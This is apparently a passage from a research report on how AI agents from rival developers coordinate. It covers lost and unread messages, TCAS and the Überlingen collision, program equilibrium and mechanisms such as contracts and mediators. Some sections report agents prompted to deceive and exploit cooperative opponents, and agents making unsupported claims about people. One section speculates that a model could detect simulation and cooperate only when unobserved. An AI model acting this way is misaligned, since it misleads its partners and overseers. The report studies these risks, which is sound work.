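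The two detection rates give a rough idea of how much unnoticed faults lower an agent's payoff, assuming it takes the fallback when it notices a fault and otherwise cooperates alone. When a fault occurs, the agent's average payoff is about 2.4 if 20.7% of faults go unnoticed and 0.7 if 76.2% do. If cooperating alone means losing 10, these averages become 0.3 and −6.9. Real announcements may have quite different detection rates, but an agent with a safe fallback is better off receiving nothing than receiving a promise that is missing its condition.

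Ordinary networks detect many errors with checksums, short numbers calculated from a message's content, but these help only with damage in transit. An agent's own software can also confuse two messages or lose one that no longer fits in the model's context, the text the model can work from at one time. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue for checks at the point where the agent uses the information. Developers could require announcements to have separate fields for the action, the condition and the deadline, so that a recipient can see when one is empty. If the sending agent calculated a checksum over all three, it would also reveal a changed deadline.

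Even when an agent notices a fault, it may not be able to identify the cause. In a further 3,780 runs, the researchers found that one network disturbance could produce several symptoms and that different disturbances could produce the same symptom. An agent that gets no reply can't tell from that alone whether the connection failed or its partner chose not to answer. If the partner is a rival, the agent may overestimate the chance that the silence was deliberate.

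Under communication faults, teams with a flat layout completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for teams arranged in a sequence and 3.2% for teams in a hierarchy. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to a second path in the flat layout, through which later agents could still get the evidence they needed.

The detailed comparisons support this explanation. When a handoff of evidence never arrived, the flat layout's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the other two layouts' rates. When the evidence arrived corrupted, it was about 42 points higher. The layouts differed by less than 0.7 points for faults in requests and observations, so flat teams were not simply better at the tasks. The large overall gap also suggests that most of the faults hit handoffs of evidence. A flat layout might help much less on a network where other messages failed more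 often.

Switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the runs that had failed, while switching to another model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. In follow-up tests of protective measures, agents could recover lost evidence if at least one path to it was unaffected, but not if the same fault reached every path.

A second source helps only if the recipient compares it with the first. Anthropic tested this with a listener that had to make 10 to 15 decisions about places it could not see, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict a true report, but nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The test used lies, but a listener could detect accidentally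 damaged reports by the same comparison.

### Unread: announcements that wait in an inbox

A message can arrive on time and intact but have no effect because the recipient acts before reading it. *When Agents Lie* and the other experiments with fixed stages rule this out by putting every announcement into the prompt before the agent chooses. In ordinary work, either the agent or its software determines when it checks for messages.

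*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) measures how much gets lost in this way. Its agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and edited the same code. Some agents' requirements contradicted each other, while others' were complementary. The agents came closer to announcing strategies than those in the other studies here, because they could agree in advance on a design or on who would own which part.

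| | Contradictory requirements | Complementary requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in which an agent wrote before it edited | 79% | 88% |
| Messages that the recipient ever read | 67% | 68% |
| Messages read before the recipient's first edit | 21% | 23% |
| Messages that came after the recipient had finished | 29% | 27% |
| Runs in which the agents reached an agreement | 59% | 74% |

The agents checked for messages mainly at the beginning and end of a turn, which is one continuous stretch of work. If two agents start at the same time, each can find an empty inbox, announce its plan and start editing, then read the other's plan only after finishing its own work. The paper attributes most coordination failures to this timing rather than to unwillingness to reply.

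Rates this low would prevent cooperation in the login example. Suppose agent 2 will switch only if it reads agent 1's announcement before acting, and the chance of this is 21%. Agent 1 then can't put the probability of cooperation above 0.21, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so it should take the fallback even though both agents are willing to cooperate. Sending several announcements would improve the odds, but by less if they all arrive during the same stretch of work.

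Agents can announce what the finished code should look like without settling who will write it. Some pairs read the messages and agreed on a design but still failed, because both agents edited the same function and their changes conflicted. In 15% of runs, one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew.

Paliskara and colleagues studied unread messages among agents arranging group orders and bookings for 4, 8 or 16 people, with each agent working for a different user. In each scenario, one person makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule. The attempt succeeds if the final order or booking honours that request. The users have competing wishes, but a reasonable compromise is usually possible. The agents mostly need to pass on what their users want, so the study provides little evidence about whether they would keep promises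 about their own actions.

Across four models, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of the episodes that ended in an order, but it was in that agent's context when the order was placed in only 47% to 67% of them. The software delivered messages between agents as if a user had typed them, and an agent could place the order before the next delivery. The order met the request in 56% to 68% of episodes when the agent had the request in context, and in 19% to 36% when it did not.

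The researchers reran failed episodes from the Claude teams, with and without changes to the rules, to test whether reading the messages would itself help.

| Change | Opus 5: requests honoured on the rerun | Sonnet 5: requests honoured on the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while the ordering agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
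| The same block, plus notes on items and confirmation by their owners | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The unchanged rerun is the right comparison, because the agents' behaviour varies from run to run and many failed orders succeed on a second attempt anyway. The block on unread messages raised the share of failed episodes that succeeded when rerun by 27.6 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 points for Sonnet 5, compared with an unchanged rerun. It eliminated about half of the failures that remained after an unchanged rerun. The further gain from notes and confirmations was within the margin of error. All these episodes had already failed once, so the percentages are not success rates for group orders in general.

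Paliskara and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, but they give their main results for one model at a time and tested the block only on Claude teams. They report no mixed-model figure to compare with the 73.1% and 62.3%. The block might still suit a mixed group because it is built into the tool that places the order. It would apply to any developer's agent, and a platform could add it without changing the agents.

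If all the agents know about the block, it also lets senders be sure that the ordering agent will have received every message delivered before the order, as common knowledge in a shared channel requires. However, a rival that wanted to delay an order might keep sending messages, so a platform would need a cutoff.

Even when a request was in an agent's context, 32% to 44% of orders failed to honour it. In 65% to 77% of team episodes, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing an item the person wanted. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in 58% of Opus 5 episodes and 53% of Sonnet 5 episodes, according to a Claude judge whose labels the researchers did not compare with human judgments. A rule that makes an agent read every message also exposes it to unsupported claims.

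Information can go unused in other settings too. In the clinic scenarios where the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 agent handling the case failed to book some patients properly, and for 57% of those patients it had all the facts by its last action. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts all four knew favoured the wrong option and the facts that each agent alone knew favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Some agents may never have mentioned the decisive facts, and others may not have insisted on them once the group had formed a view.

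A message can go unread because its recipient has been shut down or never acts. In the clinic without direct messages, the software retired an agent after five empty replies in a row. This happened in 118 of 120 episodes with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra. As a result, 75 calls went unanswered, including calls from at least 63 urgent patients, and none of those patients got an appointment in time. In the environment with a shared job budget, agents in larger teams often did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In a stag hunt that needs every agent to take part, an agent announcing its strategy to such a team would have little reason to expect success.

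In the software release described earlier, Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy that depends much less on messages. Teams that had to work out on their own which repairs to merge achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. The researchers then told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent, which dropped the last repair in its first post. Teams of both models reached 97%, though the researchers ran only five episodes per scenario. Opus 5 teams did about as well without the lead, and so did Sonnet 5 teams if the instructions also told them to drop the last repair. This is the kind of advance plan the two generals lacked, but it relied on a release manager whose ranking all four agents accepted. Agents working for rival firms may have no such person.

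## Aircraft that announce their manoeuvres

Airliners have used announcements to avoid collisions since 1990, without needing a manager to rank their claims. Many carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), an onboard computer that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one comes dangerously close. If the other aircraft also has the system, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Air traffic controllers on the ground normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS works independently of them as a last resort when they fail.

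The two computers may come from competing manufacturers. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) describes early trials in which United Airlines flew Bendix-King units and Northwest Airlines flew Honeywell units. Both had to meet the same published standard. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) developed a parallel specification, and TCAS II became compatible with it only in version 7, according to the German accident investigation bureau BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) on a 2002 collision. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added a newer system, ACAS X, to the international standards, effective November 2022.

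### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

The exchange has five steps.

1. Each aircraft's TCAS sends radio queries to nearby transponders, the devices that also answer ground radar. From the replies it works out how far away another aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left until the two are closest.
2. At high altitude, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" when about 48 seconds are left. At about 35 seconds they get a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb, climb". Two aircraft closing at 710 knots are then about 7 nautical miles apart.
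3. Before it picks a direction, the computer checks whether a message has arrived from the other aircraft. If one has, it picks the opposite direction. If none has, it decides from the positions and movements of the two aircraft. It tries to keep their paths from crossing, so the higher aircraft will usually climb.
4. The computer sends its choice over the transponder link once a second for as long as the advisory lasts. The message takes the form of a restriction on the receiver. An aircraft that has chosen to climb restricts the other to downward advisories, but the other's computer still decides how steep its descent must be.
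5. If both have chosen the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a number that identifies it on the link, reverses its choice.

Most encounters don't need the fifth step. One computer usually detects the danger slightly earlier and announces its direction, and the other matches it.

Since version 7.0, the computers can also later reverse the direction they chose if an aircraft moves unexpectedly. When both aircraft have TCAS, only the one with the lower address can start this kind of reversal, and the other must follow. It can happen only once in an encounter.

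### When no message arrives

If no coordination message has arrived when TCAS needs to act, it treats the other aircraft as if it had no TCAS and chooses a direction from the geometry of the encounter. It then keeps tracking the other aircraft and can strengthen or reverse its advisory. A lost message therefore does harm only if the two computers independently choose the same direction.

When the other aircraft really has no TCAS, protection depends on its transponder. If the transponder reports altitude, TCAS can still recommend a manoeuvre, though only the equipped aircraft will respond. If it doesn't report altitude, TCAS can only warn the pilots. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

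Manufacturers had tried other designs in the late 1960s and early 1970s. According to the FAA, these gave frequent false alarms near busy airports and protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment. The first airline to buy one would have gained almost nothing. TCAS was useful to its first buyers because it relies on transponders that most aircraft already had. A protocol for AI agents would spread more easily if it, too, helped a developer whose rivals had not yet adopted it.

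### Two safe outcomes and two collisions

The encounter can be modelled as a game in which each aircraft climbs or descends. A safe pass is worth 1 to each and a collision is worth 0.

| | Aircraft 2 climbs | Aircraft 2 descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft 1 climbs** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Aircraft 1 descends** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two safe outcomes are both equilibria, and neither aircraft prefers one to the other. If aircraft 1 believes aircraft 2 will descend with probability q, climbing has an expected payoff of q and descending has an expected payoff of 1 − q, so it should climb if q is above one half. In a third equilibrium, each aircraft picks a direction at random and they collide half the time.

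Neither side has a reason to lie, because a false message would bring the other aircraft into the sender's path. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the announcement is self-committing and self-signalling. The remaining danger is that both aircraft announce the same direction at the same time.

More messages don't remove that danger if both aircraft follow the same rule for responding to them. Suppose both announce a climb, and each gives way to the other. Both then announce a descent, detect the clash, switch back to a climb, and keep switching together. If each instead keeps its first choice, they collide. They could break the deadlock by choosing again at random, but each attempt would fail half the time, leaving a 3% chance of a clash after five attempts. Each change would also take time, because TCAS allows pilots about two and a half seconds to start responding to a reversal.

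The address rule resolves a clash with one message. The aircraft with the lower address keeps its direction, and the other reverses as soon as it learns of the clash. The designers could choose this rule in advance because it doesn't depend on the particular encounter. It only requires the two aircraft to differ in something that both can observe.

Messages on the link can still be lost, but unlike the two generals, aircraft on a collision course have no safe fallback action, so they can't wait for certainty. The aircraft with the lower address should hold its direction as long as the other is more than 50% likely to have reversed, and repeating the message every second makes that more likely.

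### The collision at Überlingen

Safety studies that the FAA cites estimated that TCAS would cut near-collisions by more than 90%, while causing a few new ones. The system can achieve this only if pilots follow its instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, one crew did not, and their aircraft collided with another near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

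The aircraft were a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots, flying north, and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board, flying west. Both were at about 36,000 feet under the control of Zurich, where a single controller was working at two desks while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alarm on his screen, and a faulty telephone line was distracting him. The BFU reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

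| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend". The crew begins to descend | TCAS: "climb, climb". The crew is already starting to descend | Finishes the instruction |
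| 33 | | The copilot points out the climb advisory. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | | The crew acknowledges the second instruction and keeps descending | Repeats the instruction, then wrongly places the Boeing on the Tupolev's right |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent". The crew complies | | |
| 13 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Nobody reacts to the report | Does not hear the report while dealing with a third aircraft |
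| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb". The copilot points this out, but the descent continues | |

The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, although their computers had coordinated correctly. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so it got the advisory to descend and the Tupolev got the one to climb. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately.

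The controller's instruction might also have worked on its own. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev had descended as it did, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet lower when their paths crossed. The TCAS instructions and the controller's were each safe, but they conflicted, and the Boeing followed TCAS while the Tupolev followed the controller.

### Why the announcement failed

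A coordination message states what the sender's computer has advised, which may not be what the pilots are doing. While the climb advisory lasted, the Tupolev's computer was in effect signalling to the Boeing that the Tupolev would climb. That announcement was false, although nobody had lied and no message had been lost.

TCAS could have corrected this by reversing both advisories, but the version on board did so only under strict conditions. One was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and they never were, because they were descending at almost the same rate. The computers also don't coordinate advisories to "increase" a climb or descent, so the Boeing's steeper descent brought it closer to the Tupolev's altitude.

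The Tupolev's pilot in command had seconds to decide whether to follow the controller or TCAS, and the rules supported either choice. His flight manual ranked a visual lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important means of avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an additional instrument, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. ICAO's procedures let pilots use their best judgement, and its clearest warning against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The BFU judged the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and named this among the causes of the accident.

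The BFU also thought he might not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advisory. If so, he had no reason to think that descending was especially dangerous. Coordination between two TCAS units is of little use if the pilots don't know about it.

The controller didn't know about it either. Under ICAO's rules, he had to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported an advisory. But TCAS did not yet send advisories to controllers automatically, and the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs. The Boeing's crew reported theirs only 23 seconds after it began, partly because the radio channel was busy.

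### A fixed order of priority

The FAA's 2011 booklet removes the ambiguity that the Tupolev's crew faced. If an advisory conflicts with a controller's instruction, pilots must follow the advisory. They may decline if following it would endanger the flight, or if they can clearly see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, but they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. After the accident report, Eurocontrol similarly gave advisories priority over everything except basic dangers such as hitting the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. *TCAS II version 7.1* lists a European regulation of December 2011 that also sets common operating procedures.

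In 1998 a European body had already issued guidance that pilots should follow the advisory in such a conflict, but it had no authority over either aircraft. Even a good priority rule fails if only some of the parties have adopted it.

The software changed too, and version 7.1 can reverse its advisories when two aircraft climb or descend together at nearly the same altitude. Engineers had developed a modification for this before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, it would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversal. The Tupolev's computer would have had to start the reversal because the Tupolev had the lower address. The Tupolev's crew would then have received an advisory to descend, which they were already doing, and the Boeing's crew would have received an advisory to climb.

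Crews do not always obey a clear rule. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew had first followed its advisory, then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigators' report that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

### How far the comparison reaches

AI agents from rival developers rarely have interests as closely aligned as those of two aircraft. An advisory typically moves an aircraft by only 300 to 500 feet, so airlines hardly care whose aircraft climbs. A fixed rule can still decide between agents that prefer different outcomes, such as different message formats. But if the agent with the lower number always got its preferred outcome, each developer would want low numbers for its agents, so someone all the developers trust would have to assign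 the numbers.

TCAS also uses only a few standard codes, which are far less open to different interpretations than sentences between language models. Even so, pilots sometimes misunderstood its spoken advisories. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite. TCAS version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off".

The equipment is certified as well. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2005) describes one way to get an installation approved. The process is slow. The standard for version 7.1 appeared in June 2008, six years after the collision, and the FAA expected the first units to be in operation in 2010 or 2011. Developers replace AI models much more often, so certifying a small, stable program that handles the coordination messages would be more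 realistic than certifying the model behind it.

That separation would recreate the weakness exposed at Überlingen, where one part of the aircraft announced a manoeuvre and another decided what to do. An AI agent might tell a rival's agent that it will switch to the new login component, and then receive an instruction from its user to wait. Aviation authorities could give the advisory priority because both crews wanted to avoid a collision and had no better information. Users would be much harder to persuade that a promise to a competitor's agent should override their own latest instruction. If users can still overrule the agent, it needs a way to withdraw its announcement before it acts, and the other agent needs enough time to respond.

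## Strategies that others can check or enforce

At Überlingen, the Tupolev's computer announced a climb while its pilots descended, and the Boeing's computer could not check what those pilots had decided. An announcement is more useful if the receiver can inspect the rule that will determine the sender's action, or if somebody will enforce what was announced. Software makes both easier, because one program can read another's code and a platform can carry out an action or a payment automatically. With these tools, agents can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where talk alone should achieve nothing.

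### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analysed games in which people submit programs instead of choosing actions. A computer runs the programs, and each program can read the text of the others before it picks an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who deviated gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to deviate.

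Tennenholtz's program also fixes a defect in the ordinary promise "I will cooperate if you cooperate", which two agents can both make and keep without cooperating. The program checks the text of the other side's program, which already exists, instead of an action the other side has yet to take, so two copies of it must both cooperate.

Tennenholtz proves a similar result for every game with a finite number of actions. Programs of this type can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. The common program lists what each player does when all the texts match and how the others punish a player whose text differs. The theorem also permits bad outcomes, since two programs that always defect are in equilibrium too. In the battle of the sexes, programs can support either message format, so agents that can read each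 other's code may still need some way to choose between good outcomes.

Agents from rival developers would fail the test for identical programs. Two programs differ if one has an extra space, or if one states the same rule in a different order, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds, each with an AI that must spend $10,000. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean streets, each fund gets 30,000 units of value, and if both fight global warming, each gets 40,000, but each does better by cleaning its own streets whatever the other does. The two AIs may need different code for their different causes, so they would defect even if both were built to reward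 cooperation.

The developers could agree on one text beforehand, but they would have to agree on a new one whenever either changed its agent. Looser tests are easy to fool. In an early tournament for such programs, many entries checked the opponent's code for a particular word. Oesterheld says in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that he thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

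### Copying what the other program does

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that responds to what its opponent does, so the wording of the opponent's code doesn't matter.

1. With a small probability e, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do whatever it does.

If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it. Each simulated program has a chance e of cooperating at the first step without starting another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. Each program in the chain then copies the cooperation of the one it simulated, and both players cooperate. Without the first step, the simulations would never end. When e is 1%, the value that Conitzer and Oesterheld use, a program runs an average of 99 nested simulations before it acts.

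An opponent that always defects gets 5 when the program cooperates at the first step, and 1 when the program simulates the opponent and copies its defection. The opponent's average payoff is therefore 5e + (1 − e), or 1 + 4e. At an e of 1%, that is 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating. Always defecting is no better than cooperating as long as e is at most 0.5.

An opponent that chooses at random can do better. Suppose e is 0.5 and the opponent cooperates half the time. The simulation is a separate run, so the opponent's choice in it is independent of its choice in the real game. Oesterheld's program then cooperates 75% of the time, and the opponent averages 3.125, slightly more than 3. Such random defection is profitable whenever e is greater than one third.

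In a stag hunt, an agent using such a program needs almost no trust, because it can find out whether its partner will cooperate instead of having to estimate it. With the payoffs of the login example and an e of 1%, the agent gets 10 against a partner that cooperates. Against a partner that always takes the fallback action, it averages 2.97, almost the 3 it would get by taking the fallback itself. If cooperating alone meant losing 10, it would still average 2.87.

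Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the opponent will. These programs also tolerate differences in how the opponent's code is written. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

Programs built on different principles don't always cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program cooperates with some proof-based programs, but not with a stricter one that also requires proof that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector. Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally with probability e, so it fails this test if the required probability of defection is 1 − e or more. The strict program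 then defects, and Oesterheld's program nearly always copies it. Two developers could therefore each build an agent that rewards cooperation and still end up with mutual defection.

Another difficulty is that simulation may never end in groups of three or more. A program with two opponents has to simulate both, and each simulation starts two more with probability 1 − e, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at each level when e is small. Simulating one opponent at random would avoid this, but if that opponent defects, the program can't distinguish an unprovoked defection from punishment of the third player.

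Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes how deep the simulations go, so every program stops at the same level. Each can then simulate all the others and see a full history of who defected when. Rival developers would need a source of random numbers they all trust. Without a shared source, simulation can support fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

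### From theory to deployed agents

These results assume that each side can see the other's program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes that full transparency is rare in practice. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models secret, and an agent's instructions may include facts its user wants to hide, such as the highest price the user would pay.

Publishing a program doesn't prove that the developer uses it, since the developer could show rivals a cooperative program and run a different one. In Tennenholtz's model, one computer runs everybody's programs, which solves this problem if everyone trusts the computer's operator. Some processors can also sign a record of the software they have loaded. This record can identify the agent's code, but not the instructions a user will give the agent later.

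A neutral operator could hold both agents and run the simulations without revealing either one's weights. The simulations could still require a lot of computation, since each simulation of a language-model agent may mean a long run with its own tools and data. Increasing e to one third cuts the average number of nested simulations from 99 to two, but the program then cooperates with one unconditional defector in three. Simulation also works only if the agent behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real meeting. In the theory, a program can't detect that it is being simulated. A language model might detect it, and could then cooperate only when the outcome doesn't count.

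Existing protocols for communication between agents were not designed for announcing strategies that others can check or enforce. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in April 2025, an agent publishes a "card" that gives its name, provider and web address, explains how to log in, and lists its skills. The original format had no field for what the agent will do if another agent cooperates, defects or stays silent. An agent could describe its strategy in an ordinary message, but the message would not bind the agent to that strategy, and proving who sent it would not show that the sender will do what it says.

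### Can language models read strategies?

A more practical option is for agents to exchange short programs written for a single meeting. Developers could keep their models' weights secret, and each side would have only a page of code to check. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can understand and write such programs.

Researchers collected 239 strategies written by people for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked AI models to read each one and predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the researchers had removed comments and descriptive class names. When they replaced every name with a meaningless string, it got 84.2% right. Models found it harder to predict strategies that involved chance. This is a drawback for Oesterheld's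 proposal, because his program depends on chance.

If an agent were right 88% of the time when it judged a program to be cooperative, acting on that judgment would make sense in the login example, where the threshold is 0.3, but only barely in Aumann's stag hunt, where the threshold is 0.875. The 88% also includes judgments that a program is not cooperative, so the accuracy of judgments that a program is cooperative could be higher or lower.

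The researchers then had agents write programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents ran on Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code as it ran. The agents then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs, for a total of ten versions. The researchers prompted some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest to deceive where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times.

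The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones moderately but did not do much better than their opponents. Programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. By then, the agents were adapting to how their opponents had played, and many had settled on variants of tit for tat. Agents that meet only once have no past play to adapt to.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if the more successful types of agent gradually replaced the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score took over from any starting mix. Cooperation was therefore not guaranteed to win, even though agents could read their opponents' code. All the agents ran on one model, so we can't tell from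 the experiment whether models from rival developers would interpret a program in the same way.

### Contracts, mediators, reputation and repetition

Agents can change the game so that each does better by cooperating, instead of checking each other's programs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this among models from four developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

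In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. A contract changes these payoffs by moving points between the players. Suppose a lone defector must give its partner 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns a player more points than defecting, whatever the other player does.

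A mediator acts for any player that hands over its decision, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. A good plan here is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, because each player gets 2 if both delegate, and a player that delegates alone gets what it would have got by defecting.

The other two mechanisms, repetition and reputation, involve multiple rounds. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees how its new partner has recently behaved. In one version, players also see how their partner's earlier partners behaved.

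Tewolde and colleagues tested the mechanisms in the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price and both receive the lower one, except that the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Almost every combination of models played each game three times under each mechanism, making more than 50,000 decisions in all.

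In the table, 0% means the models earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a calculation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
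| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under each. The large differences therefore come from how the models used the mechanisms. The near-perfect results in the last column come from people switching models, not from the models learning.

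The agents also had to design the contracts and mediators, with each agent proposing one and all of them voting on which to use. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts ensured that cooperating was never worse than defecting. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. A mixed group may therefore need only one capable member to draft its agreement.

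Contracts did not divide the gains evenly, though. Gemini without reasoning reached 114% on the same scale, earning more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude reached 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice under contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The researchers also ran a stag hunt as a check, and every mechanism except contracts solved it for those two models. A contract may be too complicated for a weaker model even when the only problem is trust.

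Reputation did worst because the models made poor use of what they saw. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Giving them more information about earlier partners made things worse. Publishing how often each developer's agents keep their announcements might therefore not lead other agents to reward the reliable ones.

*CoopEval* did not test cheap talk or programs that read each other's code. The experimenters enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan, so the results show what agents can do with a trustworthy enforcer, but not where they would find one.

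A mediator suits the login example well. Suppose it controls both halves of the program and will switch them together if both agents delegate. If only one delegates, the mediator keeps the old component for that agent. An agent that delegates therefore gets 10 if the other does too and 3 if not. It never ends up cooperating alone, even if the other agent's message goes missing. Because the mediator acts for the agents that delegate, the action taken can't differ from the one announced, as it did at Überlingen, but the user has to give up control of the switch.

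### Mediating the choice of agent

Madmon and Tennenholtz want mediators to intervene before the agents meet, at the stage they call the agent design game. Their mediator is typically a platform that has several ways to influence which agents people deploy.

Banning a design can raise the total payoff but leave one party worse off. In an example of two parties bargaining over a contract, banning the tool that looks up market prices raises the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. Party 1 gains 0.72, while party 2, which would have used the tool, loses 0.05.

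A mediator can also promise payments that it never has to make. In the example about message formats, the mediator promises each party a bonus of 8 if it chooses free-form language and the other chooses the structured protocol. Free-form language then gives each party a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator owes nothing. This works only if both parties believe that the mediator could and would pay. The result is party 1's favourite outcome.

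A fairer method is for the mediator to toss a fair coin and recommend either language to both parties or the protocol to both. Each party receives 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation, because it would lose 2 from a mismatch. Rival developers might accept this method most readily, since the mediator needs no money or power to punish, and everyone only has to trust that the coin toss is fair.

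Madmon and Tennenholtz also tried mediation on the data from bargaining between language models. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised the joint payoff by 11%, but only if the platform also excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash, which would otherwise have created an equilibrium worse than the original one. Every developer except Google would presumably object to this restriction. The vouchers mentioned earlier raised the joint payoff by about 30%, at a cost of about 10% of the original payoff.

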